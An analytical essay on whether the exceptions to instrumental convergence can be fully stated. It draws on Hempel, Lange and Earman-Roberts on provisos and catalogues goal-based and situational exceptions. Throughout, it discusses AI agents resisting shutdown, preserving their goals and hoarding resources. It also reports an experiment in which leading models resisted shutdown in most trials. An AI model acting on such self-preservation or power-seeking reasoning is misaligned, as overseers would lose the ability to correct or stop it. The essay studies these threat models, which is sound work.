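# Can the exceptions to instrumental convergence be fully stated, and does it matter for AI design?

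## What instrumental convergence claims, and how it is hedged

In the theory of artificial intelligence, instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Researchers who worry about advanced AI rely on it because it would let them predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing the machine's goal. Its best-known defenders allow for exceptions, qualifying the claim with "by default", "for most goals" or "unless counteracted". How strong the claim is depends largely on what those phrases mean.

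Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can with one that makes as many diamonds as it can. The two products have almost nothing in common, but both machines need energy, and the best way to move energy around probably depends very little on the product. Yudkowsky adds a third machine, whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. That goal looks modest, but building a fortress around the button and storing energy for repairs would both serve it.

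A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, such as paperclips, diamonds or a pressed button. An *instrumental goal* is one the agent pursues because it serves the final goal. A *convergent strategy*, which Yudkowsky writes as X, is a means that would serve most final goals. The usual candidates are acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown, keeping one's final goals unchanged and improving one's own reasoning.

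Yudkowsky also puts this semi-formally. Let Π be the set of policies open to an agent, and let U_k be the utility function for goal k, which scores each outcome by how well it serves that goal. The agent picks the policy π_k in Π with the highest expected value of U_k. A subset X of Π is convergent if it contains π_k for most goals k. X therefore doesn't qualify just because its policies are better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one, so nobody should expect travellers in general to buy the expensive one. The agent also doesn't need a separate desire for X. People on planes bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they had an independent urge to buy tickets. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for a similar reason, since most people file tax returns but few have a drive to do so.

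The claim covers only agents that are good enough at finding means to their ends. A program that does not recognize that it runs on hardware and would do better with more of it has no reason to seek more. This is not a counterexample, because the claim does not cover such a program.

### Three statements and their hedges

A *hedge* is any clause that lets a general claim survive exceptions. The oldest is in Omohundro's definition of drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess robot that values only winning games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) reasons that an unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot acquires the subgoal of not being unplugged. Since nothing in its utility function gives murder a negative weight, it may kill a roboticist who tries to unplug it. A designer would counteract the drive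 by adding something such as "prosocial terms" to the utility function. The 2013 paper also words the definition slightly differently, describing drives as tendencies that a system will act upon unless something explicitly contradicts them. Under this wording, a drive could still be present but outweighed by a stronger consideration. Designers ought to care about the difference, because the system could act on such a drive again once the stronger consideration lapsed.

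Explicitly counteracting a drive may not be enough to remove it, though. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the original paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines a designer who gives a system a revulsion against changing its own code. He expects the system to get round this, perhaps by building proxy agents or by adding an interpreted layer and changing that instead. The designer has explicitly counteracted the drive to self-improvement, yet the drive remains. The clause "unless explicitly counteracted" must then mean "unless *successfully* counteracted", but it is unclear what success means other than the absence of the drive.

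Later summaries do not always preserve the clause. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Basic AI drive*, which cites the 2008 paper, qualifies the claim with "virtually any AI system", "by default" and "unless explicitly counteracted by human designers". The words "by human designers" narrow the hedge. A machine that gathers no resources because its rivals already hold them all would count against the wiki's version, but Omohundro could reply that the rivals counteract the drive.

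Bostrom hedges his statement by limiting the range of cases it covers, without mentioning any counteracting cause. He writes that certain instrumental values are convergent in that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. The hedge applies to situations as well as goals, so a goal that calls for more resources in one situation may not call for them in another. It is not entirely clear how strong he means the result to be. Shortly before the formal statement, he describes the instrumental goals as "likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent", but in the statement itself he writes only "many", which could be a minority.

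The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also objects to the inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, and only the claim about pursuit predicts behaviour.

Yudkowsky's statement is the most heavily qualified. He writes that a convergence claim means at most that the vast majority of possible goals would imply a strategy in some class X, "by default and unless otherwise averted by some special case" for which strategies outside X are better. The special-case clause adds less than it seems to, because an agent that always picks the best strategy will pick one in X unless one outside X is better. This is true for any X, even stamp collecting. The substantive claim is that most goals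 favor strategies in X.

In the article's revision history on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, one version has "most goals" where a later one has "most compactly describable goals". The added words matter because "most" has no obvious meaning until somebody specifies how to weigh the goals. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act.

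| Statement | Hedge | Logical form | What one agent that does not pursue X would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | "unless explicitly counteracted" | Sets aside cases with a counteracting cause | The claim is false, if nothing in the case counteracts X |
| Bostrom | "a wide range" of goals and situations | Restricts the claim to part of the possible cases | Very little, since the case may lie outside the range |
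| Arbital | "vast majority", "by default" | Counts goals | Very little, since the goal may belong to the minority |

In one of Gallow's cases, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't hoard resources or improve its own mind, because either would delay the milk. Its goal contains no term against hoarding, so on a literal reading of Omohundro the agent is a counterexample, unless the words "as soon as possible" counteract the drive, in which case almost any feature of a goal could do the same. Bostrom can place the goal outside his wide range, and Yudkowsky can put it in the minority, so neither has to withdraw anything.

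Evidence could still count against their versions. Someone could argue that the range is narrow, or that there are more goals on the other side, and Gallow's paper is largely an attempt to do so. But the argument would have to be about the whole population of goals, and a single agent that doesn't fit the claim would add almost nothing to it.

### Other things being equal

Philosophers of science have encountered this kind of claim before, mostly outside physics. Economists say that an increase in demand raises the price of a commodity, *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) includes a simpler example from Canfield and Lehrer. A thread breaks if it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength, but if a magnet neutralises the effect of the weight, the thread carries the same load without breaking.

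The unbroken thread is an exception, and the magnet is a *disturbing factor*: a condition that stops the predicted outcome although the stated conditions hold. A thread under a light load is neither, because the generalisation made no prediction about it. For instrumental convergence, an *exception* is an agent or situation that meets the claim's stated conditions but in which the agent does not pursue X. None of the three authors draws this parallel with the thread. It is imperfect because the magnet is added to an ordinary thread, whereas nothing has been added to the milk agent, whose goal alone keeps it from hoarding. Omohundro's wording suggests looking for disturbing factors, but on Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's wording there may be none.

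"Other things being equal" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes a comparative reading, in which unmentioned factors stay constant, from an exclusive one, in which they are absent. The economist's law about demand is comparative, since it requires the supply to stay the same. The thread example requires the exclusive reading, because it assumes that no magnet is present.

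A convergence claim can mean that a resource is useful or that an agent will pursue it, and it can shift from one meaning to the other. With everything else constant, an agent with more energy will usually achieve its goal better, and few people would dispute that. Predicting that the agent will go and get that energy also requires assuming that no costs or other obstacles will stop it. Gallow illustrates the difference with a would-be billionaire. More money is better if all else stays the same, but all else does not stay the same while one is trying to get it. Yudkowsky's argument about resources accounts for the costs by using expected utility. He points out that an agent will use every joule it can reach if, for every plan, there is another plan with *higher expected utility* that uses one more joule. But this premise has to be true of every plan, and Gallow doubts that the extra joule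 is always worth the trouble of getting it.

Hedging the convergence claim raises two questions that are easily confused. Could anyone write a *complete list* of the exceptions, meaning one where the claim always holds if no item on the list applies? If not, is the claim still useful?

Whether the exceptions can be fully listed is a separate question from whether a full list matters in practice. A list could have the single entry "cases in which some strategy outside X serves the goal better". For an agent that always chooses the best strategy, this list is complete but useless, because nobody could apply it without first working out the agent's best strategy. People also often manage with incomplete lists. Lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, with exceptions, and a ship's surgeon could put lemons on board without knowing the exceptions.

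Stuart Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design *could* end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely *would*. They regard the weak claim as nearly certain but think the strong one needs further assumptions, for instance that the motives of generic AIs would differ from those of the many humans who turn down power, money and self-improvement. One agent with the drives is enough to make the weak claim true, however many exceptions there are, so only the strong claim needs hedging.

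### What a designer would want

A designer may want to know whether her system will resist shutdown or gather more resources than its task requires. The theory would help her most if it could provide a *criterion*, a test she can apply before deployment that settles whether the system will pursue a given instrumental goal.

A load limit on a bridge settles whether a lorry may cross, because the driver only has to compare the lorry's weight with the posted number. A sign that reads "ice possible" gives the driver a reason to slow down and watch the surface, but leaves open whether there is ice on this bend tonight. A rule like the ice sign is a *heuristic warning*, which indicates where danger may lie and puts the burden of proof on someone without settling the case.

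The load limit has hedges too. The engineer who calculated it assumed that no flood had undermined the piers and that nobody had cut through a girder. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such assumptions, which usually go unstated, provisos. Inspectors check them so the driver does not have to. A hedged claim can therefore still provide a criterion if someone can check that the hedge is satisfied.

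Omohundro's statement comes closest to a test, under which we should expect X if nothing in the design counteracts it. At most, the test would support that one inference, because finding a countermeasure does not rule out X if the system can get around it, and the milk agent casts doubt on even that inference. Bostrom's statement would give a criterion if he said where the wide range ends, but he does not.

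Yudkowsky points out a difficulty with his own version. Somebody who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for wood, and it is irrelevant, he writes, that most of the utility functions this person might have had would favour cutting it down. Similarly, a designer who knows her system's final goal can work out directly which actions serve it, so she does not need a statistic about other goals. What most goals would favour matters to her to the extent that she does not know her system's goal, or doubts that it is the one she meant to give it. With current training methods, she may be in that position most of the time.

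Yudkowsky offers the claim as a warning to designers, not as a forecast of what any laboratory will build. He says that an agent that avoids a convergent strategy would have to be built that way deliberately, as a special case. Anyone whose plans are safe only if the best way to make paperclips involves acquiring no further resources should, in his view, flag that premise as a "load-bearing assumption". Armstrong and colleagues make a similar suggestion, comparing Omohundro's agent to the simplified buyers and sellers behind a supply and demand curve. Even if the model is wrong about real systems, they argue, designers could use it by explaining how and why their own design would depart from it, and then asking whether the departure makes the design any safer.

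## Provisos in science and why they resist being written out

Around 1960, many philosophers of science thought of prediction as a kind of deduction. On this view, a scientist deduces the predicted event from a law and a description of the situation. In *A Note on Prediction and Deduction*, Canfield and Lehrer (1961) argued that if scientists had to predict this way, they could not predict anything.

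Their example is an overloaded thread that a magnet saves from breaking. We can repair the law that overloaded threads break by adding that no magnet is present. But a hand or a table under the weight would also save the thread, so the law needs clauses about those too. To end the list, we have to add that nothing else interferes, which is again a *ceteris paribus* clause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Canfield and Lehrer argue that every attempt to define this clause away brings in further clauses of the same kind.

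People predict that overloaded threads will break, and they are usually right. Canfield and Lehrer therefore accept prediction but reject the deductive account of it. For several years hardly anyone contested their argument. Coffa (1968), in *Deductive predictions*, mentions a single inconclusive reply and quotes the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller as suggesting that most so-called deductive explanations may turn out to be inductive. Coffa himself thought it worth asking whether the argument was correct.

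The regress is a good argument against adding conditions one at a time, but a weaker one against redescribing the situation. Magnets, hands and tables all save the thread by reducing the tension in it. A law about tension instead of weight would need none of the three clauses, though it might still need one about damp or heat, which can change the thread's strength. Carl Hempel, who had helped develop the deductive picture, considered a similar move in Newtonian mechanics and found that it solved only part of the problem.

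### Hempel's magnets and double stars

Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988) begins with an elementary theory of magnetism. Iron filings cling to a metal bar, so the bar is a magnet. The parts of a magnet are magnets too, so if the bar breaks in two, the poles of the halves will attract or repel each other. The halves will therefore turn until they lie in a straight line if they hang close together, at the same height, on long thin threads. A person who knew nothing of magnetism could observe the clinging filings and the aligned halves, but the inference from one to the other uses the theory.

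Every step can fail. The filings may be sticking to a lead bar coated with glue. Hempel sets this aside as a separate problem about how scientists get from observations to theory. The later steps can fail for a different reason. If the bar breaks at a high temperature, the halves may lose their magnetism. Even two working magnets will not line up if a strong outside field turns them parallel to each other or a strong draught disturbs them. The theory of magnetism does not rule out draughts, so whoever makes the prediction assumes there are none, and this assumption is a proviso in Hempel's sense.

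He does not think it helps to call provisos *ceteris paribus* clauses. "What other things, and equal to what?" he asks. He prefers to think of a proviso as an assumption of completeness, and explains this with a double star, a pair of stars in orbit around each other. Let S1 describe the masses, positions and velocities of the two stars at one time, let S2 describe their state at a later time, and let T be Newton's theory of motion and gravitation. The prediction then has the form

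(P · S1 · T) → S2

where the dots mean "and". P is the proviso that, between the two times, nothing affects the motions of the stars apart from the circumstances that S1 specifies. Without P the inference does not go through. A third star might pass close by, in which case S2 would be false although S1 and T were both true.

Hempel distinguishes this kind of completeness from the familiar advice to use all the evidence one has. A scientist can follow that advice perfectly while some of her information is false. A proviso requires S1 to include every factor that in fact affects the outcome, whether or not anybody has heard of it. Diligence therefore makes a proviso more likely to be true but cannot guarantee it. In Hempel's example of a violated proviso, astronomers before 1846 calculated the orbit of Uranus from the pull of the sun and the known planets, and got some of its movements wrong.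 They could have used every observation available to them and still have left out Neptune, which nobody had yet discovered.

For the double star, P has to exclude a great deal: electric, magnetic and frictional forces, the pressure of radiation, and also, Hempel adds, any telekinetic, angelic or diabolic influences. It is hard to see how anyone could write this down in the language of physics, since no physical theory includes the claim that the forces it deals with are the only ones. But Hempel, who credits the point to the philosopher Michael Friedman, notices a short cut. In Newton's second law, f = ma, the letter f stands for the *total* force on a body, whatever its origin. The proviso can therefore take the form of an equation for each star:

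total force on the star = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the stars, r is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant, so the right-hand side is the pull of the other star. If the equation is true and the force points towards the other star, then friction, radiation and devils together make no difference to the star's motion, even though the equation doesn't name any of them.

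Someone still has to find out whether the equation is true of these two stars. Hempel adds that applying the theory to a particular case again requires provisos, namely that whoever computed the total force took all the relevant influences into account. The equation specifies what the forces must add up to, but not which forces are present. An astronomer could try to work backwards, since the total force on a star equals its mass times its acceleration. But she is trying to predict its future acceleration, and its past acceleration is a guide only if no new influence appears. She can therefore use Newtonian mechanics to state the proviso exactly, but not to establish that it holds.

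### Flying birds and heated bars

A hedge is *definite* if it names every factor it excludes, and *indefinite* if it excludes whatever interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, writes a definite hedge as "for every d, if A(d) and C(d), then B(d)", where C states the extra conditions. Its example of an indefinite hedge is the generalisation that, other things being equal, birds can fly. One could exclude penguins and ostriches, then birds with broken wings, birds with oil on their feathers and birds in a chamber without air, but any finite list can leave out some bird that cannot fly. Anyone who wants a generalisation without exceptions therefore has to exclude all disturbing factors, whatever they are.

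Hempel's equation does not fit neatly under either heading, because it names no factors, as a definite hedge in this sense would, yet it is clear what would make it false. It works because anything that changes a star's motion has to act through one quantity, total force. Ordinary talk about birds has no such quantity. A clipped wing and a lack of air both keep a bird on the ground, but a birdwatcher has no single measure that covers both.

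Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, argues that much of physics is in the same position as the birds. His main example is the law of thermal expansion. When the temperature of a metal bar of length L₀ changes by ΔT, the length of the bar changes by

ΔL = k · L₀ · ΔT

where k is a constant for the metal in question. As it stands, the law is false, because the bar may not lengthen by this amount if someone is hammering it inward at one end. So one adds that nobody is hammering on the bar. But a rigid casing around four of its six sides would also interfere, and so the list begins to grow.

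Hammering also does not always cause an exception. Lange points out that if the blows are soft enough and the bar lies on a surface with very little friction, the bar will slide along instead of being squeezed, and will expand just as the law predicts. The condition "nobody is hammering on the bar" therefore excludes some cases where the law holds, as well as failing to exclude others where it does not. Narrowing the condition to hammering that compresses the bar would identify the disturbing cases by their effect on the bar's length, which is what the law was supposed to predict. Treating every item on the list this way would reduce the list to "unless the bar's length changes by some other amount".

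Convergence claims face the same difficulty. Urgency keeps Gallow's milk agent from hoarding resources, but it cannot be listed as an exception without qualification, because an agent whose only goal is to cure a disease as soon as possible might well begin by acquiring laboratories. Urgency stops an agent from gathering resources only when gathering them would take more time than they would save. With that qualification, the exception is as hard to apply as the catch-all exception for cases in which some strategy outside X is better.

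Lange uses the metal bar to pose what one can call the *falsity-or-emptiness dilemma*. Without a hedge, the law is false, because the relation it states between temperature and length does not always hold. With the hedge "in the absence of other relevant factors", it no longer states any particular relation, because the hedge does not specify which factors are relevant. Lange writes that it is then no better than the statement that the relation "holds when it holds". He finds both sides of the problem in the philosopher Ronald Giere, who wrote in 1988 that "the number of provisos implicit in any law is indefinitely large" and that the difficulty was to add restrictions without making the law trivial. Lange also attributes the dilemma to Hempel, though he admits that Hempel never presents it explicitly.

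Other laws also need long lists of conditions. Snell's law relates the angles at which light enters and leaves the boundary between two materials. According to Lange, it requires particular temperatures and pressures, no electrical or magnetic potential difference across the boundary, light of a single colour, and materials that are uniform, transparent and not doubly refracting. Lange still sees value in such laws, which scientists use to explain events and to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. He thinks scientists' shared background understanding gives the open-ended hedge enough content. But the dilemma remains for anyone who wants the hedge to be clear to a reader without that background.

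### Why provisos are not just more assumptions

Philosophers already had a reason to think that no experiment tests a law on its own. The Duhem-Quine problem, named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, is that a prediction always depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as on the law. Someone who measures the expansion of a bar assumes, for instance, that her thermometer works. If the prediction fails, she can blame the thermometer and keep the law. Provisos resemble these assumptions but may not simply be more of them.

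Hempel argues that provisos raise a stronger difficulty than the Duhem-Quine argument does. That argument assumes that the law and the auxiliary assumptions together imply the prediction. On Hempel's view, even a comprehensive system of hypotheses implies no prediction about observations, because the step to the observation still depends on a proviso. In his schema, a faulty thermometer would make S1 false, while a hammer leaves S1 true but incomplete. He excludes measurement errors from the proviso, P, because asserting S1 already means asserting that it is true.

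Lange observes that the difference between Hempel's problem and Duhem and Quine's depends on how one regards the sentence "There are no disturbing factors". If that sentence can serve as an auxiliary assumption, then a finite set of assumptions implies the prediction, and provisos add nothing to what Duhem and Quine had said. Hempel must therefore think the sentence is unacceptable, and Lange supposes he thinks so because it is empty. On this reading, provisos are a new problem only if such hedges have no definite content.

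Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, read Hempel differently. They think he was concerned that a proviso uses terms from the theory itself, not that the list of exceptions is long. He states the whole proviso for the double star in one sentence, but that sentence contains the theoretical term "force". Hempel does make this point at some length. He writes that if we think of a theory as an instrument for turning observations into predictions, it needs an instruction manual that specifies when to use it, and the manual will have to use theoretical terms. Someone who could only report what she saw, without knowing any mechanics, could not check whether the conditions for using the instrument were met.

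Both readings have some support. The total-force equation is finite, as Earman and Roberts emphasise. But Hempel also calls provisos "elusive", and near the end of the paper he writes that the idea of the relevant provisos has no precise explication. He probably would not have written this if he had thought that the equation solved the problem in general.

### Whether the hedge belongs to the law

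Earman and Roberts also have a more basic objection. They reserve the term "proviso proper" for a qualification without which a law would be false. The law of thermal expansion needs one, because a bar that is being hammered is a counterexample to the unqualified law. Newton's laws don't need one. If a passing star pulls a double star off its predicted course, that doesn't make f = ma or the law of gravitation false. The astronomer was wrong to assume that she had listed all the forces. Hempel's provisos are therefore conditions for *applying* a law, not parts of the law itself. Hempel's own wording supports this reading, since he describes a proviso as a clause about a particular application of a theory and denies that it could be attached to the theory as a whole.

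Keil reaches a similar view in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*. He argues that a law has exceptions only if it is read as a claim about what regularly happens. Two charged bodies do not move as gravity alone would move them, but the gravitational force between them is still what Newton's formula gives. Keil also argues that a *ceteris paribus* clause is indexical, like "here" and "now", and so belongs in a statement about a single case. If he is right, it makes little sense to put such a clause into a general law.

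This defence of Newton assumes that the gravitational force is a real part of the total force. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that component forces are real, and Lange does not want the law's status to depend on such a controversial question. Earman and Roberts reply that physics explains the components by their sources, which are masses for gravity and charges for electricity. They add that some fundamental laws do not involve component forces. Einstein's field equations, for example, relate the curvature of spacetime to matter and energy without any qualification. The reply seems strong enough for their purpose, because they need only some unhedged laws to refute the view that every law is hedged.

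Giere had suggested another way to protect laws from exceptions. On his account, Newton's laws describe a model, for instance an imaginary universe that contains only the sun and the earth. They are true of the model without any proviso, because it contains nothing else that could interfere. But this only moves the proviso from the law to the choice of model, because somebody then has to decide which real systems the model fits and how closely. Earman and Roberts object that nothing in Giere's account settles this.

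Lange objects to Giere using the example of a pendulum with a magnet beneath it. A physicist can solve this problem easily because she already knows how to calculate the pull of gravity and only has to add the pull of the magnet. If the law of gravitation merely described certain models, accepting it for ordinary pendulums would not commit her to using it for this one.

Eliot (2011), in *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, argues against Earman and Roberts that Hempel and Lange are discussing problems that belong to a single cluster. Eliot does think Hempel departs from the usual problem, but because he confuses it with scepticism. One can always worry that some unsuspected influence is at work, even when a proviso is as clear as the total-force equation. The same worry would apply to a complete list of exceptions, since someone could have the whole list and still wonder whether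 one of the items was present. Emptiness is a different fault, because an empty hedge leaves nothing definite to wonder about.

Earman and Roberts accept that, even if they are right about fundamental physics, the dilemma remains almost everywhere else. Economists, biologists and even physicists who study heated bars describe things that people can observe without knowing any fundamental theory. If Hempel is right, the fundamental laws imply nothing definite about such things without a proviso stated in the terms of the fundamental theory, so those laws leave room for exceptions to any generalisation about prices, birds or metal bars. Earman and Roberts allow that an economist might still find a generalisation that is true without exception, but they think there are very few. *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith 2002) argues that merely adding "ceteris paribus" to an otherwise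 unproblematic claim makes it untestable.

Earman and Roberts discuss an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer that comes close to instrumental convergence: "If a person wants something, she'll take steps to get it." She may not if she wants something else more. That exception is easy to state because it also concerns what she wants. But many physical conditions in her brain could also stop her, and Schiffer points out that many of these wouldn't match anything we would call a desire or a belief. Nobody could list them in those terms. The same is presumably true of machines, since a hardware fault can keep an agent from acting on its goal without being a fact about the goal.

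Convergence claims, like claims about thermal expansion, need a hedge. The milk agent shows that "the agent will acquire resources" is false as an unhedged prediction about every capable agent, so the defence of Newton's laws does not cover it. A related principle is exact: an agent that always picks the best policy pursues X whenever that policy belongs to X. Expected utility, which ranks the policies, resembles total force because it combines everything that matters to the agent into a single figure. One can even state the proviso for a particular prediction exactly, as the condition that nothing left out of the calculation would change which policy scores highest. But Hempel's further proviso still applies, because someone has to make sure that the calculation included every relevant consequence.

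The comparison with Newton also fails in one respect that leaves the designer worse off than the astronomer. The law of gravitation gives the pull between two stars whatever other forces are present, so the astronomer can calculate that part of the total force before she knows the rest. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer no corresponding rule for how much an extra unit of energy adds to an agent's expected utility, and the amount depends on the agent's goal and situation.

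## The known exceptions to instrumental convergence and why the list stays open

Defenders of instrumental convergence have conceded many exceptions, usually one at a time and in passing. Some depend on the agent's goals, some on its situation, and others on what sort of agent it is. A complete list would have to cover all three kinds.

### Exceptions that come from the goal

The simplest exception is an agent whose goal forbids the means. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using any superconductors. Superconducting cables may be the best way to carry energy, but this agent will not build them. It will still want to carry energy efficiently, so it will presumably use the next best cable. The agent is therefore an exception to the claim that agents converge on using superconductors, but not to the claim that they converge on transporting energy efficiently.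 How many exceptions a convergence claim has depends partly on how broadly it describes the means.

Acquiring resources is a much broader strategy, and Yudkowsky's example of an agent that does not try to acquire as much as possible needs two properties. Its utility function includes an impact penalty, a term that lowers the score of plans with large effects on the world. Its goals can also all be achieved with limited effort within a limited region of space and time. He expects such an agent to acquire only the minimum its task requires. Either property alone may not be enough. An agent with an unlimited goal may accept the penalty to get more of what it wants, and without a penalty, nothing discourages an agent from using many more resources to make success slightly more certain.

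An agent may also have several final goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that self-preservation could serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences. Even if survival helps with one goal, predicting what the agent will do therefore also requires assumptions about its other goals and how much weight each has. Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals. An agent that ordinarily resists shutdown might therefore accept it if continuing to operate would cause such a catastrophe.

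The argument for keeping one's final goals unchanged looks stronger. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it keeps the one it has. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the argument assumes an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function and is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter that function.

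Even so, Bostrom allows for four kinds of exception, which the reading notes *Instrumental convergence thesis (131-140)* list as social signalling, social preferences, preferences about one's own goals, and storage costs. An agent might adopt a goal because it makes a good impression, or because others want it to have that goal. It might have wanted all along to become more compassionate. Or it might delete part of its goal to save storage space, if that part was unlikely ever to matter. Only the wish to become more compassionate comes from the goal itself. Signalling and social preferences depend on who else is around, and storage costs depend on how the agent is built.

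### Exceptions that come from the situation or the agent

A chess program usually protects its pawns, because losing them usually makes checkmate less likely. When giving up a pawn makes checkmate more likely, it gives up the pawn. Its goal is checkmate in both cases, and it has no separate drive to protect pawns, though someone watching it might think it does. Similarly, as Yudkowsky notes, a paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal, at least until the factory had produced all the paperclips it was going to.

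Many exceptions of this kind involve other agents. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which may make it easier to strike deals. In another of Häggström's stories, an even more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive expects obeying to result in more paperclips, the reasoning that previously favoured keeping its goal now favours changing it.

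Assuming more about an AI's environment can also strengthen the case for instrumental convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this point in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. They suggest that AIs may exist in hostile conditions, where people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models, and that a desire for self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. They accept that the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

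Whether an agent's limitations create exceptions depends on how the claim is worded. Yudkowsky's version doesn't cover a system that does not optimise, but such a system would be an exception to the EA Forum wiki's version, which covers "virtually any AI system". In *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, the strength of convergence depends partly on where an agent lies on a spectrum of rationality, so there may be no sharp boundary between exceptions and other cases.

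A system might also optimise very well without caring about the world outside it. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* defines goal-agnostic systems as those that value only the way they turn inputs into outputs, so they have no internal motive to acquire resources. But a system that predicts text may still describe a plan for acquiring resources if somebody asks it what a resource-seeking agent would do.

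Exceptions that rest on a system's limitations may not last. According to Arbital in 2016, machine-learning programs were not yet capable enough to show convergent behaviour. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the experimenters had asked the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the models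 wanted to survive, but they did find ways around a shutdown, which programs in 2016 could hardly have done.

### Whether rationality requires keeping one's goals

Häggström's captive changes its goal because doing so is to its advantage. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make the more radical claim that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality because they want their claim to cover agents with almost any ends.

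An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Suppose an agent abandons its goal. While it had the goal, it had not yet failed to achieve it. Afterwards it does nothing to achieve the goal, but it no longer has that goal. The authors conclude that the agent is never means-irrational.

An obvious objection is that the agent makes its mistake earlier, when it decides to let the goal go. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose her goal and never finish the wall. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

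The authors had anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will later lack the means to one's goal. But they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself, because someone who drops a goal no longer has it when she fails to achieve it. The critic answers that being means-irrational consists in neglecting the necessary means to one's goal, not in failing to achieve it, and that Marian neglects those means on the first day.

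Another commenter states the issue formally, by comparing agents that maximise two different quantities:

E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)] and E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and V₀ and Vₜ are the agent's values now and at time t. An agent that maximises the first quantity judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to keep them. An agent that maximises the second judges each moment by the values it will have then, so, as the commenter points out, it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

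Southan responds to such criticisms by saying that the argument does not concern any specific utility function or predict what an AI will do. He accepts that preserving a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. He denies only that instrumental rationality forbids giving them up.

The critics seem right about an agent that ranks its options by its present goal, since for Marian not pressing the button is the worse option. Gallow, who is otherwise sceptical of convergence, also finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires, even if they are picked at random. But the dispute shows that a list of exceptions would have to take into account how an agent regards a future in which it wants something else, because knowing that an agent wants paperclips doesn't tell us this.

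A commenter in the same discussion described another exception, an agent that plans only two steps ahead and wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing people could not produce extra paperclips in the second step, the agent loses nothing by dropping the clause about killing in the first step, because it will act the same way without it. The agent then no longer has the clause, even in situations where it would have made a difference.

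### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) questions whether the usefulness of resources gives an agent a reason to acquire them. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are. It follows that almost any such agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. Sharadin accepts the first premise, but thinks the truth of the second depends on what "promotes" means.

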